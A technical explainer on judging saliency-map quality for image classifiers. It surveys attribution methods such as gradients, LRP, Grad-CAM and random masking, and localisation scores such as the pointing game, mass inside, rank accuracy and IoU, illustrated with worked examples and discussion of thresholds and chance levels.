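# Object localisation, explanation continuity and explanation selectivity as measures of saliency map quality

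## What a saliency map is and why it is hard to grade

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an array that scores each pixel or region of an image for its contribution to a model's output. Researchers mostly draw these maps for image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return a number for every category they have learned, such as "boat" or "goldfish". The numbers come with no explanation, and a saliency map is meant to provide one by showing where in the picture the evidence for a category lay.

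Dozens of procedures produce these maps, and they often disagree about the same picture, so people who rely on a map need a way to judge its quality. Three measures recur in the literature. Localisation scores measure how well a map lines up with an object that a person has outlined. Explanation continuity measures how little the map changes when the image changes slightly. Explanation selectivity measures how fast the model's output drops when someone removes the parts that the map ranks highest. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), presents both continuity and selectivity as criteria and supplies much of the notation below.

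### From an image to a map

An image $x$ has pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and $f(x)$ is a classifier's output for one chosen category. A saliency method takes the classifier, the image and the category, and returns a map $R(x)$ that gives each pixel $i$ a relevance score $R_i$.

The choice of category matters because a classifier can give one photograph high scores in several categories, each with its own saliency map. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ran ResNet50, a standard classifier, on a photograph of two birds. It gave scores of 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". On the map for "person", most of the relevance lay on the left-hand bird. Something about that bird was apparently raising the "person" score, although the photograph contains no person.

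Many methods take $f(x)$ to be the raw class score rather than the probability that the network computes from it in its last step. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

### The methods

**Sensitivity analysis** starts from the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel. The relevance of a pixel is its derivative squared:

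$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Simonyan and colleagues used a close variant, the absolute value of the derivative, and took the largest value across the three colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. The squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to $f(x)$, so Montavon and colleagues conclude that the method explains changes in the output rather than the output itself; for a car detector, it shows what would make the image more or less like a car.

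**Gradient × input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, x_i$$

A pixel now scores highly only if the model responds to it and it is present in the image. The formula comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a sum of simple terms. The approximation leaves a remainder for most functions, but not for a network of ReLU units (units that pass on a positive sum and output zero otherwise) without bias terms, because doubling the network's input doubles its output. The relevances then add up to $f(x)$ exactly.

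**Deep Taylor LRP** is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, without losing any on the way. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived its rules. Suppose neuron $k$ in the upper layer holds relevance $R_k$, and neuron $j$ in the layer below has activation $a_j$ and a connection of weight $w_{jk}$ to $k$. Then

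$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^{+}}\, R_k$$

where $w^{+}$ keeps positive weights and replaces negative ones by zero. Each neuron splits its relevance among the neurons that excited it, in proportion to how much each contributed, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels, where the first layer has a slightly different rule. The derivation expands each neuron's relevance around a nearby point at which it is zero. It assumes biases of zero or below, and it treats as constant a quantity that is only roughly so.

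The map that LRP produces depends on which of its rules is used. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that one of them, the ε-rule, gives the same result as gradient × input in a ReLU network.

The methods give different results even for a single neuron, such as $f(x) = \max(0,\; 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3)$. For the input $(1, 4, 1)$, the output is 5. The last row of the table shows how much the output falls when each input is set to zero on its own.

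| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| Deep Taylor LRP (ReLU rule) | 2.14 | 2.86 | 0 | 5 |
| Setting the input to zero | 3 | 4 | −2 | 5 |

Sensitivity analysis ranks input 2 last, and every other method ranks it first. Both rankings are calculated correctly. Input 1 has the largest weight, so a small change to it moves the output most, but input 2 combines a small weight with a high value and contributes more to the output of 5. Input 3 lowers the output. Squaring hides this, and deep Taylor LRP assigns input 3 zero relevance.

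**Grad-CAM** works further up in the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern responds at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each grid to get that grid's weight, and then add up the weighted grids:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

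The ReLU discards positions that count against the category. For VGG-16, a common classifier of the time, the result is a 14 × 14 grid that has to be stretched to the size of the image, so the map is coarse. But it separates categories well. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covered only the cat, and the map for "boxer" covered only the dog. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient-based method, gave almost the same picture for both categories.

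**Occlusion** needs no gradient. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of the image and recorded what happened to the classifier's output. **Random masking**, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many parts at once. It draws $N$ random masks $M_n$, multiplies the image by each, and averages the outputs for the masks that leave a given pixel $\lambda$ visible:

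$$R_\lambda \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

Each mask starts as a coarse grid of zeros and ones, which the method enlarges smoothly and shifts by a random number of pixels. The grid is coarse because masking single pixels independently could change the classifier's output in ways that have little to do with the picture's content. Occlusion and random masking both depend on a removal rule, which sets what replaces the hidden part (such as black, blur or an average colour). Measuring selectivity requires the same choice.

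### No correct map to compare with

A classifier is easy to grade because each test image comes with its right answer. A saliency map has no such answer key, because the network learns from examples without being told which pixels to use, and nobody knows afterwards which ones it used. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) give this as the reason evaluation is hard. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) add in *Quantus* that there is no universally accepted definition of a correct explanation. Asking people for the answer does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation.

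If the map for "person" highlights a bird, the network may really be responding to the bird when it scores "person", which is how Petsiuk and colleagues read it. Or the method may have put the relevance in the wrong place. The map looks the same in both cases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving method and artefacts of altering the image.

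Even when we know the function completely, we may not be able to say which attribution is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a starting point of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line between the two points. Since $x_1$ is the smaller value all along that line, it gets all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs from their starting values to their final values one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second input is switched, so each input gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

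Their remedy was a set of axioms that any method should obey. Axioms rule out some maps but can still allow absurd ones. In the paper on deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues ask that relevances be non-negative and add up to $f(x)$. A map that spreads $f(x)$ evenly over all the pixels meets both conditions for every image, as does one that assigns the entire score to the first pixel.

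In practice, the disagreement is large. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical order). They conclude that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because the maps measure different things. The table above partly supports this conclusion. But a map that assigns relevance to a part of the image that cannot influence the output is wrong under any interpretation, and Rao and colleagues built a test for this case.

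### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map can seem good because it matches what the model relies on (faithfulness) or because it matches what a person would mark as important (plausibility). Jacovi and Goldberg separated the two in an opinion piece on language models, and complained that much of the literature conflates them.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results per category from an image search engine. It did well on further images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set, where it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. A map that highlighted a stethoscope would have been more plausible, since most people would look there, but it would have hidden the fault.

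Evidence from outside the maps is also consistent with the network having relied on gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the two groups and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%. This does not prove that each map highlighted the right pixels.

Most users want a saliency map to be faithful, but nobody can observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions. In Grad-CAM's first evaluation, for example, Selvaraju and colleagues tried to show that their maps were faithful by comparing them with maps from another saliency method, occlusion, on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was weak at 0.254, though higher than the 0.168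 for guided backpropagation.

### The tutorial and the Quantus toolkit

The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues grew out of a session at ICASSP 2017, a signal-processing conference. It appeared as a preprint in June 2017 and in a journal in 2018. The tutorial defines an explanation as the collection of features, in a domain people can understand, that contributed to a decision on a given example. Under this definition, an explanation must be faithful to what the model did with one image, whether or not a human observer approves of it.

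Most of the tutorial describes methods, each with its own mathematical justification. Near the end, the authors ask what makes an explanation good, whichever method produced it, and how to test for this quantitatively. They propose two criteria, continuity and selectivity. Deep Taylor LRP does best on both in their illustrations, but all three authors had helped to develop it, so results from other groups deserve more weight.

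The tutorial does not include localisation among its criteria. It does mention work that adds up relevance inside and outside an object's bounding box, the rectangle drawn around it, but that work uses the sums to measure how much the model depends on the object as opposed to its surroundings. The same sums can grade the map only if we assume that the model depends on the object.

Quantus, an open-source Python toolkit, implements all three criteria and sorts its metrics into six categories. Its localisation metrics include the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The continuity test is a robustness metric, which means it measures how stable a map is when the input changes slightly. Selectivity is a faithfulness metric, as is pixel-flipping, which removes features from most to least relevant and records the output.

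Hedström and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a narrower sense, for metrics that test whether features with higher scores affect the model's decisions more strongly. A good result on such a metric is evidence of faithfulness in the wider sense, but it also depends on the removal rule and on how the classifier behaves on images with missing pieces.

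## How the overlap between a saliency map and an object is scored

Localisation scores come from the older problem of finding objects in photographs with a classifier trained only on image labels. Labelling an image "duck" is quicker than drawing a box around the duck by hand. If the map for "duck" is bright on the duck, a box around the bright area locates the bird, even though the training images had no boxes. Researchers call this weakly supervised object localisation. Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps for it in 2013, and the field grew quickly after Zhou and colleagues published class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, in 2016. CAM works only for networks that average each grid of their last convolutional layer into a single number before classifying, and it weights each grid by the strength of its connection to the class.

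Later methods mostly tried to widen the bright area, because CAM tends to pick out the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. A box around the face is a poor box for the duck, as Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. But if the aim is to explain the classifier, a map that marks only the face may be exactly right, provided the classifier relied only on the face. Researchers who study localisation and those who study explanation nevertheless use much the same scores.

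Every score below compares a map of relevances $R_i$ with a region $G$, the set of pixels annotated as the object. Two small maps show how much the scores can differ. Each has 16 pixels and a total relevance of 20, and the object is the top-left 2 × 2 block, in bold.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{4}&\mathbf{1}&3&2\\ \mathbf{1}&\mathbf{0}&1&0\\ 3&2&1&1\\ 1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{4}&\mathbf{4}&5&0\\ \mathbf{3}&\mathbf{3}&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

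Map A has its peak on the object, but most of its relevance is scattered elsewhere. Map B covers the whole object, but its peak lies one pixel outside.

### Thresholding and intersection over union

The oldest approach turns the map into a region and compares the two regions. It keeps the pixels that reach a threshold $\tau$ and divides the area that the regions share by the area that they cover together, which gives the intersection over union (IoU):

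$$P_\tau=\{i : R_i\ge\tau\},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P_\tau\cap G|}{|P_\tau\cup G|}$$

If the threshold is half of each map's maximum, five pixels in map A reach the threshold of 2, and one of them is on the object. Those five pixels and the object together cover eight pixels, so the IoU is 1/8, or 0.125. In map B, five pixels reach the threshold of 2.5, four of them on the object, and the IoU is 4/5, or 0.80.

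Many datasets provide boxes only. The usual procedure then finds the largest connected patch of pixels above the threshold, draws the tightest box around it, and compares this box with the annotated one. An image counts as correct if the IoU of the two boxes reaches a second threshold $\delta$, normally 0.5. Over $N$ images, the box accuracy is

$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(\mathrm{box}_n(\tau),\,B_n)\ge\delta\big]$$

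where $B_n$ is the annotated box and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The largest patch in map B takes in the stray 5, so its box is three pixels wide and two high. Its IoU with the object is 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough at $\delta = 0.5$ and too little at 0.7. If the 5 had been in the bottom-right corner, away from the object, the procedure would have discarded it and drawn a perfect box. A box score thus depends on where the misplaced relevance lies as well as on how much of it there is. Map A fails outright, since its largest patches have only two pixels and neither touches the object.

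A saliency map gets a higher IoU if it covers the whole object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) criticise this in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* because a classifier may well rely on only part of an object's surface.

### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) avoided both the threshold and the demand for full coverage. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, they proposed the pointing game, which looks only at the highest-scoring pixel. The tester picks a category that is present in the image, computes the map for it, and finds the maximum. If the maximum lies on any object of that category, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. Accuracy is worked out for each category $c$ and then averaged over all $C$ categories:

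$$\mathrm{Acc}_c=\frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c+\text{misses}_c},\qquad \mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{Acc}_c$$

Averaging by category stops common objects from dominating the score. Suppose a method hits on 720 of 900 images of people and 20 of 100 images of toothbrushes. Counting all the images together gives a hit rate of 74%, whereas averaging the rates for the two categories, 80% and 20%, gives 50%.

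The usual protocol also takes its datasets and margin from that paper. The datasets are two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC (the 2007 test set of 4,952 images, with 20 categories) and COCO (about 40,000 validation images, with 80 categories). The margin widens the target region by 15 pixels on every side. Zhang and colleagues added it because CAM's maps were only seven cells across on the shorter side. On an image 224 pixels high, one cell spans 32 pixels, so the margin is about half a cell. This is generous for small objects, since the target region for a square object 30 pixels wide grows from 900 pixels to about 3,400. In the 4 × 4 example, a margin of one pixel would turn map B's miss into a hit.

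The protocol also reports results on a "difficult" subset, because pointing at an object that fills the frame is trivial. An image counts as difficult for a category if that category's objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. Zhang and colleagues' best method was a contrastive form of excitation backprop. Excitation backprop passes a signal down through a network's positive weights, much as deep Taylor LRP does, and the contrastive form subtracts the map for "anything but this category". This method scored 85.1% on all of VOC and 72.3% on the difficult subset. On COCO it scored 53.8% and 48.3%. PASCAL's annotations separately flag some individual objects as difficult, and the benchmark code that Facebook published skips a category in an image when all of that category's objects carry the flag.

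The position of a map's maximum is a poor guide to where the rest of its relevance lies. In *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022), a map for "zebra" with 61.6% of its relevance on the zebras and a map for "person" with only 14.7% on people both counted as hits. Maps for "horse" and "boat" had 64.6% and 52.6% of their relevance on the object but counted as misses because their maxima fell just outside the outline.

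One remedy is to let more pixels point. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) describe such an extension in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, and credit it to Gu and colleagues. Every pixel above a threshold now counts as a hit if it lies inside the box and as a miss if it lies outside. The accuracy is the same fraction as before, hits divided by hits plus misses. The threshold follows from a percentage that the tester chooses:

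$$E=\frac{\#(R_i\ge\tau)}{\#(R_i>0)}$$

Iwana and colleagues call $E$ the energy of the map, but the formula counts pixels regardless of how much relevance each one holds. A tester could instead select the fewest pixels that together hold a given percentage of the relevance, which can give a different result. In map A, half of the relevance lies in the three pixels with values 4, 3 and 3. One of them is on the object, so the accuracy is 0.33. Selecting close to half of the map's 11 positive pixels gives five pixels, again with one on the object, so the accuracy is 0.20. For map B, both methods select the same three pixels and give an accuracy of 0.67.

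### Mass inside

A more direct remedy is to use all the relevance and ask what share of it lies on the object:

$$\text{Mass inside}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}R_i}{\sum_{i}R_i}$$

Map A has 6 of its 20 units inside, so it scores 0.30, and map B has 14, so it scores 0.70. The score uses no threshold, and a map can score 1 without covering the object, for example if all its relevance is on a single pixel of the duck's face.

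This measure has three names. Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy and introduced it along with CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) call it the energy-based pointing game in *Score-CAM*, and Raatikainen and Rahtu call it the Weighting Game. The formula is the same in each case but the region differs, so scores published under the three names are not comparable. Arras and colleagues use exact masks. Wang and colleagues use bounding boxes, and only on images where the category has a single box that fills no more than half the picture. Raatikainen and Rahtu widen the mask by four pixels on each side because, they say, the outer edge of an object may help to identify it.

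Mass inside is also sensitive to a constant added across the whole map. If 1 is added to every pixel of map B, the object holds 18 of 36 units and the score drops from 0.70 to 0.50, although the order of the pixels is unchanged and the picture looks much the same. This may explain why random masking, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, scored higher than plain gradients on the pointing game but lower on mass inside. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, ran the pointing game on VOC with the network VGG-16, where random masking scored 86.9% and gradients 76.3%. Wang and colleagues measured mass inside on 500 ImageNet photographs with the same type of network, and random masking scored 36.3% and gradients 41.3%. Random masking averages probabilities, so even an irrelevant pixel normally receives a positive score. The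 two studies also used different photographs, so these positive background scores are only a likely explanation.

### Scores that use only the order of the pixels

Relevance rank accuracy, the other measure that Arras and colleagues proposed, ignores the size of the scores and keeps their order. If the object has $K$ pixels, take the $K$ highest-scoring pixels of the map, $T_K$, and see how many are on the object:

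$$\text{Rank accuracy}=\frac{|T_K\cap G|}{K},\qquad K=|G|$$

The object in the example has four pixels, so the score is the fraction of each map's four highest-valued pixels that fall inside it. In map A, these have values 4, 3, 3 and 2 (one of several 2s), and only the 4 is inside, so the score is 0.25. In map B, they have values 5, 4, 4 and 3, and three are inside, so the score is 0.75. A uniform background level of saliency does not affect this measure.

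A perfect rank accuracy requires every pixel on the object to outrank every pixel off it, which amounts to full coverage. Arras and colleagues present mass and rank accuracy as measures that do not require relevance to match the object's outline, but this is only partly true of rank accuracy. If the threshold keeps exactly $K$ pixels and a fraction $r$ of them are on the object, the IoU is $r/(2-r)$, so rank accuracy and IoU always rank maps of the same object in the same order. Ties also cause problems for sparse maps. If a map's only positive pixel is on a four-pixel object, its rank accuracy can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1, depending on which zero-valued pixels the software ranks next.

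Rank accuracy looks at one cut-off, and other measures combine all of them. At each threshold, precision is the share of selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the threshold selects:

$$\mathrm{Prec}(\tau)=\frac{|P_\tau\cap G|}{|P_\tau|},\qquad \mathrm{Rec}(\tau)=\frac{|P_\tau\cap G|}{|G|}$$

The extended pointing game reports this same precision at one chosen threshold. Average precision lowers the threshold step by step from the map's maximum and adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall:

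$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_{l}\mathrm{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_l)-\mathrm{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

For map B, lowering the threshold to 4 selects three pixels, two of them on the object, so precision is 0.67 and recall rises from 0 to 0.5. At 3, precision is 0.80 and recall reaches 1. The sum is 0.33 + 0.40 = 0.73. Map A scores 0.45 by the same calculation. Choe and colleagues call this score PxAP and use it for datasets with masks. They pool the pixels of all test images, so images with large objects affect the score more than images with small ones.

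ROC AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of background pixels selected at each threshold. The area is the probability that a random pixel on the object scores higher than a random pixel off it, with ties counting half.

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|G|\,|\bar G|}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in\bar G}\Big(\mathbf{1}[R_i>R_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[R_i=R_j]\Big)$$

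Here $\bar G$ is the background. The example has 4 × 12 = 48 pairs of one object pixel and one background pixel. In map B, each object pixel has a higher value than every background pixel except the one with value 5, so the score is 44/48, or 0.92. In map A, the object pixel has the higher value in 26 pairs, counting each tie as half, so the score is 26/48, or 0.54.

When the object is small, ROC AUC can be high even if the map highlights the wrong place. For example, in an image of 10,000 pixels with an object of 100, a map might rank 400 background pixels above the whole object and the other 9,500 below it. The AUC is 9,500/9,900, or 0.96, because the object outranks most of the background. But the 400 highest-ranked pixels all lie outside the object, so the maximum misses it, the rank accuracy is 0, and the average precision is about 0.11.

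| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, no margin | hit | miss |
| Accuracy of the pixels holding half the relevance | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mass inside | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| Average precision | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| ROC AUC | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The measures disagree in the same way on real maps. With the network GoogLeNet, the contrastive form of excitation backprop did best at pointing among the methods Zhang and colleagues tested. When they drew boxes from the maps on ImageNet and required an IoU of 0.5, it got 57.0% of the images wrong, while the plain form had the lowest error, 38.7%. They explain that the contrastive maps usually cover only an object's most distinctive part, which helps with pointing but makes the boxes less accurate. Raatikainen and Rahtu found a smaller reversal on COCO with the network ResNet50.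 Guided backpropagation scored higher than Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, on mass inside (24.5% to 20.4%) but lower in the pointing game (25.9% to 29.8%).

### The threshold problem

Any score that applies a threshold to the map partly measures whether the threshold suits the method. Maps from different methods are on different scales, so researchers first normalise each map, either by dividing it by its maximum or by rescaling it to run from zero to one. This aligns the ends of the scale but not the values in between. If a method output the squares of map B's values, every pixel would keep its rank, but only three would still reach half the maximum, and the IoU would drop from 0.80 to 0.40.

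Choe and colleagues showed that this had misled the field. Papers between 2016 and 2019 reported steady progress over CAM, with the share of images given both the right label and a good enough box rising from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of bird photographs. Many of these papers cut every map at a fixed threshold, usually 0.2 of the normalised range. Others tuned the threshold, in one case by looking at a few example images, and some chose their settings on the test set. The newer methods spread relevance more widely over the object, which gives bigger boxes at a given threshold. A bigger box at 0.2 does not mean that the map separates the object from its background any better, since cutting the CAM map at a lower threshold would also have enlarged its box.

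To remove this effect, they scored each method at its own best threshold:

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta)=\max_\tau\,\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)$$

The threshold is the same for all images in a test, so a method cannot adjust it for each image. Choe and colleagues then retrained CAM and five successors on three network designs and three datasets, allowing each method the same number of annotated images for tuning. CAM averaged 63.8%, and the best successor beat it by 0.2 percentage points. They attribute the earlier gains partly to the threshold, but also to differences in training and in how much box annotation the methods had implicitly used. They later revised the score to average over $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, because a single value tests for only one degree of precision, and to consider every patch above the threshold instead of just the largest.

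The best threshold varies a good deal between methods. In their ImageNet test, Zhang and colleagues expressed it as a multiple of each map's mean value and tuned the multiple on separate images. The best multiple was 5 for plain gradients, 1 for CAM and 0 for the contrastive form of excitation backprop, whose maps were so narrow that the lowest threshold tested worked best. Results in the extended pointing game also depend on the threshold. Iwana and colleagues compared their own variant of LRP with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate when the threshold included fewer than 67% of the positive pixels, and their own method was more accurate above that, so either method could have ranked first if the paper had reported only one threshold.

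Choosing the best threshold requires annotated boxes, which people who localise objects from labels alone are not supposed to have. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that methods still took their thresholds from the test set's boxes, and that localisation became significantly worse when both the threshold and the model were chosen without boxes. Using automatically generated boxes for the validation images recovered most of the loss. The objection matters less when the aim is only to grade saliency maps, because grading requires annotations anyway and giving every method its best threshold treats them all alike. For datasets with masks, average precision removes the need to choose a threshold.

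### Boxes, signs and classes

Annotations are either boxes or masks, and a box includes any background in its corners. If the object in the 4 × 4 example were L-shaped and left the bottom-right pixel of its block empty, its box would be unchanged. Map B would still have 0.70 of its mass inside the box, but only 0.55 inside the mask. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that masks would have been more accurate than the boxes they used. The pointing game results use boxes for VOC and masks for COCO, so part of the gap between the two may come from the annotation.

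Some methods produce negative relevance, and if the tester leaves it in, mass inside may no longer be a valid share. Suppose the object's pixels are all positive and add up to 6, while the background's are all negative and add up to −4. The formula then gives 6/2 = 3, but a share can't exceed 1. Setting negative values to zero gives 1.0, and taking absolute values gives 0.6. Zeroing ignores evidence against the category, while taking absolute values gives it the same weight as evidence in favour.

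The same question arises with colour images, because many methods assign a score to each of the three colour channels. For a pixel with scores of 3, −2 and −1, the sum is 0, the largest absolute value is 3, and the sum of the absolute values is 6. Zhang and colleagues used the largest absolute value for gradients and noted that the mean gave worse results. Arras and colleagues found no agreed rule, so they tried ten and reported whichever gave the highest score for each method and each measure. This is a fair way to compare methods at their best, but it overstates how well they all would do in practice, because a user with an ordinary photograph has no known correct answer to help choose the rule.

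Zhang and colleagues also blurred the noisier maps slightly before looking for the maximum, which improved their scores a little. Fong and colleagues needed such a step to play the pointing game at all, because their method returns masks in which nearly every pixel is either on or off, so there is no single highest one. They added up masks of four sizes and blurred the result. Fong and colleagues also re-ran several older methods using the same trained networks as Zhang and colleagues. Plain gradients on VGG-16 scored 76.3% on VOC, against 76.0% in the original paper, but deconvolution, another gradient-based method, scored 67.5% instead of 75.5%, a gap larger than many of the differences between methods. Zhang and colleagues had used an improved version of deconvolution and blurred its maps.

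The tester also has to decide which category the map should explain. The pointing game uses a category that is in the picture, whether or not the classifier recognised it. Choe and colleagues do the same so that classification errors do not affect the localisation score. Arras and colleagues use the category the classifier predicted. The VGG-16 network that Iwana and colleagues tested ranked the right label first for 69.63% of ImageNet images. For the other 30%, a map for the true category explains a score that did not decide the classifier's prediction. A map for the predicted category explains the mistake, but the picture may contain no object of that category to draw a box around.

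## Chance levels, central objects and scores that reach the ceiling

A localisation score means little unless we know the chance level, which is the score of a map that contains no information about the model or the image. The chance level depends on how much of the image the annotated region fills, and it can be high for ordinary photographs.

### What an uninformed map scores

Suppose the annotated region $G$ takes up a share $a = |G|/d$ of an image with $d$ pixels. If a map's maximum is equally likely to fall on any pixel, its chance of a hit in the pointing game is

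$$P(\text{hit})=\sum_{i\in G}\frac{1}{d}=\frac{|G|}{d}=a$$

The expected accuracy over many images is the average of $a$. The usual 15-pixel margin raises the expected accuracy from 1.8% to 6.8% for a square object 30 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 pixel image.

Mass inside has the same chance level. A uniform map with value $c$ at every pixel scores $c|G|/(cd)=a$. A map of random positive values also scores $a$ on average if the procedure that generates it favours no pixel, because each pixel's expected share of the total is then $1/d$. The mass inside of a random map with thousands of pixels is nearly always close to $a$, whereas the pointing game scores a single image as either a hit or a miss.

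In the 4 × 4 example, the object fills a quarter of the image, so the chance level is 0.25. Map A, with 0.30 of its mass inside the object, is barely better than a uniform map, and its rank accuracy of 0.25 is what random scores would give on average. Unlike the other scores, ROC AUC has a chance level of 0.5 whatever the size of the object.

Box accuracy can also count a box as correct when it doesn't locate the object. A box drawn around the whole picture has an IoU of $a$ with the annotated box, so at $\delta = 0.5$ it counts as correct whenever the annotated box fills at least half of the picture.

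The most forgiving score for small objects is pixel accuracy, which comes from image segmentation. It is the share of all pixels, object and background alike, that the thresholded map puts on the correct side:

$$\text{Pixel accuracy}=\frac{|P_\tau\cap G|+|\bar P_\tau\cap\bar G|}{d}$$

Here $\bar P_\tau$ is the set of pixels below the threshold. A map that selects no pixels classifies all the background correctly and scores $1-a$. In the 4 × 4 example this is 0.75, compared with 0.56 for map A at half its maximum and 0.94 for map B. False positives lower the score, but only slightly when the object is small. If an object fills 100 of 10,000 pixels and a map selects 300 background pixels and none of the object, its pixel accuracy is 96% but its IoU is 0.

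The same thing happens in practice. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared six saliency methods on six networks, using photographs with exact masks and averaging over 19 thresholds. IoU ranged from 0.007 to 0.16, but pixel accuracy stayed between 0.59 and 0.71. On ResNet101, the paper's own variant of integrated gradients had nearly eight times the IoU of an older variant, IDGI (0.162 against 0.021), but its pixel accuracy was only slightly higher (0.66 against 0.63).

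### Why the centre of a photograph does better

A random point is a weak opponent, because a method can ignore the image and still choose a better place to point. Let $p_i$ be the probability that such a method puts its maximum at pixel $i$, and $q_i$ the share of test images in which the annotated region covers that pixel. Then

$$P(\text{hit})=\sum_i p_i\,q_i$$

Random pointing has $p_i = 1/d$ and scores the average of the $q_i$. Always pointing at the same pixel scores that pixel's $q_i$, which for the best pixel is at least the average. On photographs the best pixel is usually near the centre.

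Objects often cover the centre of a picture, partly because people aim cameras at their subject. The centre would have an advantage even if they didn't, because an object has to fit in the frame. Suppose a box spans a fraction $w$ of the picture's width and is equally likely to be at any position inside it. If $w$ is at least one half, the box always covers the vertical midline. If $w$ is smaller, it does so with probability $w/(1-w)$, and the same holds for height and the horizontal midline. A box spanning 30% of the width and 30% of the height therefore fills 9% of the picture but covers the centre 18% of the time. One that spans half of each fills 25% and always reaches the centre. Any box that fills more than half of the picture also contains the centre, because it must span more than half of both the width and the height.

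When Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, they found that always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC and 27.7% on COCO. The form of LRP they tested on CNN-S, an improved version of the early network AlexNet, scored only 68.1% on VOC. The same combination beat the centre on COCO, with 32.5%, so the LRP maps did contain information, but VOC was too easy to show it.

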